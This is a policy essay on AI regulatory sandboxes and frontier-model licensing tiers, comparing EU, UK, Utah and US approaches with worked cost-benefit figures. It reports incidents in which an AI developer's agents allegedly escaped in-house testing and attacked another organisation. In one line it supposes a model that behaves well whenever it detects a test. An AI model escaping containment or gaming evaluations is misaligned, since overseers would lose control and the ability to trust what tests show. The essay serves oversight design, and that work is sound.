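A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under the supervision of a regulator, which relaxes some rules or explains in advance how they apply. Unlike an exemption for small developers, it is temporary, and a firm has to apply for it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who borrowed it from clinical trials. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, admitted the first group of firms to its sandbox in 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counts 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

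### From application to exit

Suppose Fern, a European startup, builds a tool on another company's language model to help banks decide whom to lend to. The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, so Fern must show that its tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

Fern applies to the sandbox in its own country. The European Commission's *Article 58* calls for applicants to get an answer within three months and for small firms to enter free, apart from exceptional costs. If there are more applicants than places, officials have to choose. Spain's first call for applications gave 20% of the marks for how innovative or technically complex a product was. Ahern notes that ranking firms this way is outside regulators' usual skills and leads to complaints that they are picking winners.

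Fern and the authority then agree on a test plan. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* describes draft EU rules that require the plan to cover objectives, timing, methods and safeguards. Fern's plan might limit the test to six months, one bank, 500 borrowers and loans of up to €1,000, and require a bank employee to check every refusal. Even if nobody repaid, the bank would lose at most €500,000.

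During the test, officials watch the results and tell Fern what the law requires. They can suspend the test if they find a serious risk that Fern can't reduce.

Sandboxes differ most in which rules they relax. Some financial regulators waive requirements case by case, but the AI Act offers much less relief. Data protection and consumer law still apply in its sandboxes, and Ahern thinks the Act itself probably does too. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, Fern avoids fines under the Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows official guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage to others.

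When Fern leaves the sandbox, it gets a report on what it did and learned, and written proof of the work if it asks. Whoever assesses the tool later must take these documents "positively into account", but the documents don't prove that the tool complies. Ahern lists this lack of proof among the reasons firms may not apply, along with worries about confidentiality. If the documents did prove compliance, customers might trust a product too much because it had been through a sandbox.

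### Evidence from British finance

In the main study, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche compared firms' fundraising before and after they entered the FCA's sandbox. Entrants became more likely to raise money, and the average amount they raised increased by about 15%. According to Finextra's *Sandboxes help fintech startups raise money*, this is probably because a place in the sandbox reassures investors who worry about how regulators will treat a new product.

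Comparing a firm with its own past controls for permanent differences between firms, but not for when they apply. A startup may apply to a sandbox just as it prepares to launch, when it would have raised more money anyway.

Hellmann and colleagues found no such increase. For fundraising, they compared 38 sandbox startups, each matched with another fast-growing startup from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms raised capital in more quarters than their matches (17.4% against 12.8%), but they did so slightly more often before entry (19.6%) than afterwards (16.2%). In a similar sample, the sandbox firms had about twice as many employees as their matches and did not grow significantly after entry. This suggests that stronger firms got in, either because they were more likely to apply or because the FCA chose them.

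But the study covered too few firms to rule out a useful benefit. Its estimates are compatible with sandbox entry raising a firm's chance of getting funding by about five percentage points a quarter, which would be a large gain. The two studies also used different statistical models, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* reports that firms that completed tests in the FCA's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and that the sandbox cut the average time to authorization by 40%. Much of the difference between these firms and their peers could have existed from the start if the FCA admitted better firms and the best of those finished their tests.

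Hellmann and colleagues found signs that sandboxes help firms outside them. When a startup entered a sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more companies raised money after a year. This may be because other firms copy a solution that the regulator has already accepted. But a boom in one part of finance could draw firms into both the industry and the sandbox, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled trial's.

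A regulator could run such a trial by choosing among qualified applicants by lottery and comparing those admitted with those who were not. Finance may have enough applicants. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026) reports that two FCA services received more applications by mid-2026 than in all of 2025, and that 37% of applications involved AI. There are too few frontier developers for a lottery to provide strong evidence.

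### AI sandboxes in Europe and the United States

Each EU country originally had to open at least one AI sandbox by August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. When legislators agreed on the delay in May, only one of the 27 countries had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The Future of Life Institute counts more than one, including Denmark's, so the number probably depends on the definition of a working sandbox.

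The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox. In September the Commission also proposed a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees this recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

The US bill would relax rules much further. Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* says AI developers could ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations while they tested a product or offered it temporarily. Cruz's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, says developers could experiment "while still preserving accountability". The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented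 mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Legisletter's *S. 2750* (2025) lists no action since Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025.

Utah already has a regulatory sandbox program for AI. The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement* reports that the first participant was ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers. ElizaChat shares data with the state and talks to officials about safety, according to Government Technology. In January 2026, Utah approved another agreement to try using AI to refill prescriptions. National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* (2026) names Texas as the other state with a structured program for AI pilots.

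| | EU AI Act | Utah | SANDBOX Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Every country needs a sandbox by August 2, 2027 | Operating | In committee |
| What a firm can get | Guidance, protection from some fines, an exit report | Lower penalties, extra time to fix violations, limited exemptions | Waivers or changes to federal regulations |
| Time limit | Depends on the project; officials can extend it | 12 months, plus one 12-month extension | Ten years in total |

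Utah can remove a firm from its sandbox for breaking the law or its agreement, and the firm then faces the usual penalties. Taking part doesn't amount to state approval, according to FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2025). A 2026 Utah Legislature bill keeps the state AI policy office's duty to report every November on participation and outcomes. The Better Utah Institute says the bill also creates a "joint interpretation agreement", in which officials and a company formally settle how existing law applies to a product. That would give a startup certainty without relaxing any rule.

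### Building on a model and training one

These programs mostly suit firms like Fern, which build products on existing models. Each product has a particular use, so officials know which rules matter, and they can limit the damage by capping the number of customers. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to give firms in one FCA program access to its Claude models, according to Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026). That helps startups enter the market for financial apps, but it doesn't help Elm, the challenger training its own model, and could win Anthropic customers Elm would have wanted. A regulator could reduce this effect by offering several companies' models.

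Article 57 covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and the exit report it provides for is useful mainly in assessing high-risk systems. The AI Office's sandbox could admit a chatbot that Elm built on its own model. But Elm would still have to meet the Act's separate duties for the model, and taking part in the sandbox would not count toward them.

The American bill, the SANDBOX Act, would do even less for Elm at present, because it would waive federal rules and none requires approval of a frontier model. If Congress passed a licensing law, a developer might try to use the SANDBOX Act to avoid some of that law's requirements. A ten-year waiver could cover 13 successive models if each were sold for nine months. Congress should therefore specify in any licensing statute whether other agencies can waive its rules.

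Early contact with the regulator could still help a company training a frontier model. In the earlier example, a 15% risk of an unpredictable refusal was enough to stop Alder's project. If a sandbox reduced that risk to 5%, the project's expected value would be about $214 million, more than its $200 million cost, and Alder would go ahead.

Money is a harder problem. Ahern suggests that sandboxes could give startups computing power, and a government could afford this for testing. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost about $1.4 million at the price assumed earlier. Alder's training run costs $176 million, over 100 times as much, so paying for training would be an industrial subsidy.

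A small trial also can't contain every danger. Fern's test limits the possible loss because each borrower can cost the bank at most €1,000, but one user of a dangerous model could help cause a catastrophe. Limiting the number of customers doesn't help if a model escapes during in-house testing, as OpenAI's agents did. If a developer gave 500 testers the weights, any of them could leak a copy.

Small trials can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A trial with 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a launch with 10 million would produce about 100 cases. Officials need to search for such failures deliberately instead of waiting for users to find them.

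### A sandbox for frontier developers

For companies like Elm and Hazel, the sandbox should be a secure place to test a model before outsiders can use it. It would keep the model off the internet, record what its agents did and protect the weights from theft. Specialists should try to break out of the sandbox before it hosts a real model, because OpenAI's test environment failed in this way.

Admission to the sandbox should be automatic for any first-time developer above the compute threshold, at least while there are few of them. Officials then wouldn't have to judge which company was most innovative, and incumbents couldn't fill the places. Elm should be able to join while it is still training its model. If it applied afterwards, a three-month wait would use up a quarter of its cash before the first test.

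The government should provide the evaluations free. Five reviewers for a month, at the salary assumed earlier, plus $1.4 million of computing, would cost about $1.6 million per model. Ten models a year would cost $16 million, not counting the facility. Free evaluations wouldn't cover all of the $30 million that a full review might cost Hazel, which would still have to fix any problems the tests found.

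Sandbox test results should count toward any later approval. The exit report would identify the exact version of the model and list every test and score. The licensing authority would have to accept those scores unless the model had changed by more than a set margin, the tests had changed because of a new danger, or someone had found an error. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, assessors only have to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent", so they decide how much weight to give a sandbox report.

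Developers may avoid the sandbox if they expect punishment for bad results. The law should therefore rule out fines for a dangerous capability that a developer discovers there, provided the developer reports the finding and doesn't release the model until it has reduced the risk. The developer should remain liable for damage, and officials should keep their power to stop sandbox activity. The people who advise a developer in the sandbox shouldn't decide on its license, because they may be reluctant to refuse a model they helped to fix.

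The program must stay voluntary in practice. If the licensing authority approved only models that had been through the sandbox, developers would face a second approval stage that no statute required. The authority should publish approval rates and waiting times separately for participants and other applicants, so that Congress could tell if this was happening.

Other developers should also benefit. Spain intends to publish technical guides from its first group of participants, and a frontier sandbox could likewise publish its test methods and the fixes that worked, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A challenger that never used the sandbox could then run many of the same tests itself.

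## Weighing the safety each tier adds against its cost

A sandbox can make a licensing law cheaper to comply with, but a legislature still has to decide whether licensing prevents enough harm to be worth having. That depends on what officials can learn under each tier, how quickly they can act on it, and what they would still miss.

### What officials can learn and check

Guha and colleagues ask whether developers can technically comply with a proposed AI rule, and whether the government has the staff and powers to run it. Disclosure seems to do well on both counts, because the developer gathers the information and officials don't have to agree on what counts as safe. But the information is of little use if nobody checks it. In 1994, as random checks of American food labels declined, the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely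 on the food industry.

Registration lets officials know who is building what, and it gives each model a name so that they can connect two incident reports about the same model. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. But they also cite a sample of clinical trials in which almost 55% broke federal rules on reporting results. Late reports could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, yet officials had avoided punishing anyone.

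A threshold of 10^26 operations covers only a handful of models, so a frontier register is unlikely to be swamped, even though Hugging Face alone hosted over 120,000 models when that concern was raised. Finding qualified staff is a more serious problem, because fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. The shortage would affect a licensing office most, since its staff have to judge models as well as collect facts about them.

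Outside auditors could do some of the oversight. Financial accounting has one set of standards for how companies report their income and debts, and another for how auditors check those reports. Frontier AI has no settled standards for either, so two competent auditors could examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. The blueprint proposes starting with government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could later check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government would decide whether the framework is good enough.

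### California's first year

SB 53, California's reporting law, took effect in January 2026 and is the longest-running American trial of a reporting duty for frontier models. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, the law leaves developers to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check what they say. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California needs stronger evaluators and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

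So far California has relied on developers' disclosures more than it has verified them. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments to the bill had already narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection.

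Two newer laws may help, but slowly. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), one creates state-approved verifiers, with the approval criteria due in May 2027, and the other creates a compulsory register of AI auditors in 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

The best American evidence on how a reporting duty works is not yet available. Under SB 53, developers report incidents confidentially through a portal run by Cal OES, California's emergency office, so the public doesn't yet know how many they have reported. Annual summaries begin in January 2027 under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

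The incidents that changed the debate became public in other ways. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behavior (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). The same month, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

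If a broader reporting duty required developers to report 20,000 incidents and an official spent one hour on each, reading them would take ten people a full year. The Carnegie report treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California still has to make.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the attorney general accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, but it is significant that the state turned first to older and broader laws.

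*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. The state's own proposals followed two days after the lawsuit. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The summer's incidents seem to have revived the idea of a shutdown requirement. In June, CSIS had found that such requirements lost support after the fight over SB 1047, and that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one.

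Even a stronger version of SB 53 would cover only some harms. CalMatters (2025) reports complaints that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. Those omissions are reasonable in a law about catastrophes, but they mean the law can't be judged as a general answer to AI's harms.

### What testing before release has caught

CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation center, now has the access it once lacked. CSIS notes that it has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is much harder to find out what the testing has achieved. For example, CAISI examined GPT-5.6 further during the limited preview, but the accounts described earlier mention no flaw that CAISI found and OpenAI then fixed.

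The clearest repair of the summer was the new classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the model's release, in response to a report from Amazon researchers. This is good evidence that outside testers can find weaknesses a developer missed, and that a developer can fix a hosted model quickly. But a licensing law depends on government reviewers catching dangerous models before release, and this case doesn't show how often they would.

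CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could publish how many serious faults they find before release and how many of those faults developers fix, without giving technical details. Until they do, estimates of what compulsory testing would add will be mostly guesswork.

### Acts that a developer can undo

If officials can reverse a mistake, they have less reason to demand proof of safety in advance. A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but nobody can recall published weights. This suggests requiring developers to notify officials of hosted releases, which officials could stop, and requiring prior approval only for publishing weights.

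Suppose a model helps criminals do $10 million of damage a day. If the model is hosted, and officials take ten days to notice and three more to stop it, the total damage is $130 million. If the developer has published the weights, the damage might continue for two years, until software companies fix the weaknesses the model exploits, and total $7.3 billion. Blocking the release in advance would prevent about 56 times as much damage in the second case.

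Foreign competitors reduce that advantage. If a comparable model appeared in another country after six months, criminals could switch to it, and blocking the first model would prevent only about $1.8 billion of damage. That is still almost 14 times the figure for the hosted model.

Blocking publication of a model's weights also limits outside scrutiny, far more than blocking a hosted release does. Guha and colleagues point out that open access makes misuse easier but also makes outsiders more likely to discover serious flaws, as has happened in cybersecurity. A licensing authority could preserve some of this benefit by letting independent researchers examine the weights in a secure facility before it decides, but they wouldn't replace the thousands of people who might study a public model.

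A developer can withdraw a hosted model, unlike a published one, but may not be able to undo harm the model has already caused. If a hosted model gives someone workable instructions for making a pathogen, that person still has them after the developer switches the model off. The developer also loses the ability to withdraw the model if someone steals its weights, which in effect publishes them.

A stop power therefore works best against harms that build up with use, such as fraud and much ordinary hacking. It is a poor defense when one user needs only one conversation to cause harm. For a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, requiring approval before a hosted release could add nearly as much safety as requiring it before the weights are published. The duty should therefore depend on the kind of danger as well as the kind of release.

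### Harm before any release

The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still testing its models in-house. According to the attorney general's complaint, it lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. Even a regulator that issued a stop order within an hour of hearing from OpenAI would have been too late. Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited but warns that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

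This is a serious problem with relying on a stop power alone, but approval may not have done better. A release license would have come too late, and inspectors for a training license would have examined OpenAI's test environment before the agents that exploited it existed.

The complaint suggests another remedy, a duty to report escapes. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) puts the alleged number of escapes at more than 80. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If they are true, a duty to report the first escape could have warned officials weeks earlier. But OpenAI would have had to notice that escape, so the duty would also need a minimum standard for monitoring.

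Inspection during development could also help. ARI's blueprint would apply its standards to models that developers use only internally, and government examiners would check the models and the developers' practices. Developers would report how far AI was automating their research every quarter and within four business days of any material change. California's recommendations go further and would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

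An examiner who watches while work continues burdens a challenger far less than a reviewer who must finish before work can start. Elm, the larger imaginary challenger, would have to give the examiner some staff time and access to its systems, but it could keep training. For harms that occur before release, inspection by an examiner who can stop the work therefore looks like a better first choice than prior approval. The exception is an experiment whose first failure could be catastrophic, where officials need to judge the containment before the experiment begins.

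### A break-even rule

A legislature can compare approval with the next lighter tier by asking whether Δ*p* × *H* is greater than Δ*C*, where *H* is the size of the harm in dollars, Δ*p* is the probability of averting it that approval adds, and Δ*C* is the cost that approval adds. All three should cover the same period, such as a year. If notification with a stop power would avert a harm 60% of the time and approval would avert it 70% of the time, Δ*p* is ten percentage points.

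Suppose approval costs $500 million a year more than the lighter rule. The second column of figures shows what happens if the cost is $750 million:

| Size of the harm | Extra probability needed at $500 million | Extra probability needed at $750 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50 percentage points | 75 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| $100 billion | 0.5 points | 0.75 points |
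| $1 trillion | 0.05 points | 0.075 points |

American state laws treat a risk as catastrophic if it could cause about $1 billion in damage. The risk of a harm that size might justify requiring a report or an audit, but it would hardly ever justify requiring approval, because no review is likely to lower the probability of harm by 50 percentage points. Approval requirements therefore have to be aimed at much larger disasters.

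In the hacking example, approval for the hosted model could save at most $130 million, so it would fail the rule even if it always worked. To pass for the published weights, approval would need to raise the chance of averting the damage by about seven percentage points, or by 28 if a foreign substitute would arrive within six months.

The probability is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose that under the lighter rule there is a 2% chance each year that a new model will cause a $100 billion disaster. Suppose also that reviewers would recognize the dangerous model 50% of the time, and that 40% of the time a model from somewhere else would have caused the same disaster anyway. Approval then lowers the annual chance of disaster by 2% × 50% × 60%, or 0.6 percentage points. That reduction is worth $600 million a year, just enough to justify spending $500 million. If reviewers recognized the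 dangerous model only 10% of the time, perhaps because it behaved well whenever it detected a test, the reduction would fall to 0.12 percentage points, worth $120 million, and approval would cost about four times what it saved.

A small change in one uncertain number reverses the conclusion about whether licensing is worthwhile. Better tests would strengthen the case for licensing even if the models became no more dangerous.

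### Counting weaker competition

The added cost, Δ*C*, should include more than officials' salaries and developers' spending on tests. Delay can cost a challenger more than the profit it expects to make, and if that challenger never enters the market, customers lose too.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models and one more successful challenger would push prices down by 1%. Keeping that challenger out would cost customers $1 billion a year. Much of that money would go to the incumbents, but some would be a real loss to the economy, because some people would use AI less and companies would have less reason to improve it. If the loss is a quarter of the total, the extra cost of approval rises from the example's $500 million to $750 million. Approval would then no longer be worth its cost in the disaster example, because it would have to cut the chance of disaster by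 0.75 percentage points and cuts it by only 0.6.

Nobody has measured this price effect for a frontier licensing law, because no country has had one long enough. Evidence from other industries is stronger on how regulation affects the entry of new firms than on how it affects safety. When the FDA moved medical devices to a less strictly regulated class, more new firms entered, but the effect on patients was less certain. It would be a mistake to treat either the harm to competition or the chance of a catastrophe as zero just because it is hard to measure.

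A government can estimate what its staff and computing would cost, and developers can say roughly how a month's delay would affect them. The size of the worst harm, the reviewers' success rate and the chance that a foreign model would do the same damage are much less certain.

The break-even test is little help with extreme harms. For a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, approval passes if it has a 1-in-20,000 chance of averting it, and nobody can estimate a probability that precisely. Almost any safety rule will pass for people who fear extinction and fail for people who think such fears are baseless. Both groups can still use the test to compare two ways of spending the same $500 million. Guha and colleagues suggest, for example, that controlling laboratories and the materials for making pathogens might reduce the danger of biological weapons more than controlling language models. If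 so, the laboratory and material controls could deserve funding first, even if approval passes the test.

### The tiers compared

The ratings below assume a high compute threshold and competent officials. "Entry cost" means the burden on a challenger such as Elm.

| Rule | Safety gain | Entry cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification alone | Small, because officials can't act and may not be able to check what they read | Very low | Fair on cost; weak on safety while SB 53's incident reports stay confidential |
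| Registration | Small by itself, but it gives officials a complete list for other rules to use | Very low, if a complete filing takes effect at once | Fair; older registers have had some benefits and many late filings |
| Notification with a stop power | Large for hosted models whose harm builds up with use; small for published weights | Low, unless officials use the power unpredictably | Weak; mostly reasoning, plus the suspension of two models in 2026 |
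| Waiting period with a stop power | Larger, because officials can find a danger before release | Moderate, mainly from delay | Good on how merger reviews work; weak on whether reviewers can spot a dangerous model |
| Inspection during training and internal use | Potentially large for escapes and theft, which release rules miss | Moderate, but work can continue | Weak; the main model is bank supervision |
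| Approval before a hosted release | Large mainly where a single use could be catastrophic | High | Good on entry costs in medicine; weak on safety for AI |
| Approval before publishing weights | Potentially the largest, until a comparable model is available elsewhere | High, especially for developers that give their models away | Weak on the size of the gain; strong on the fact that nobody can recall the weights |
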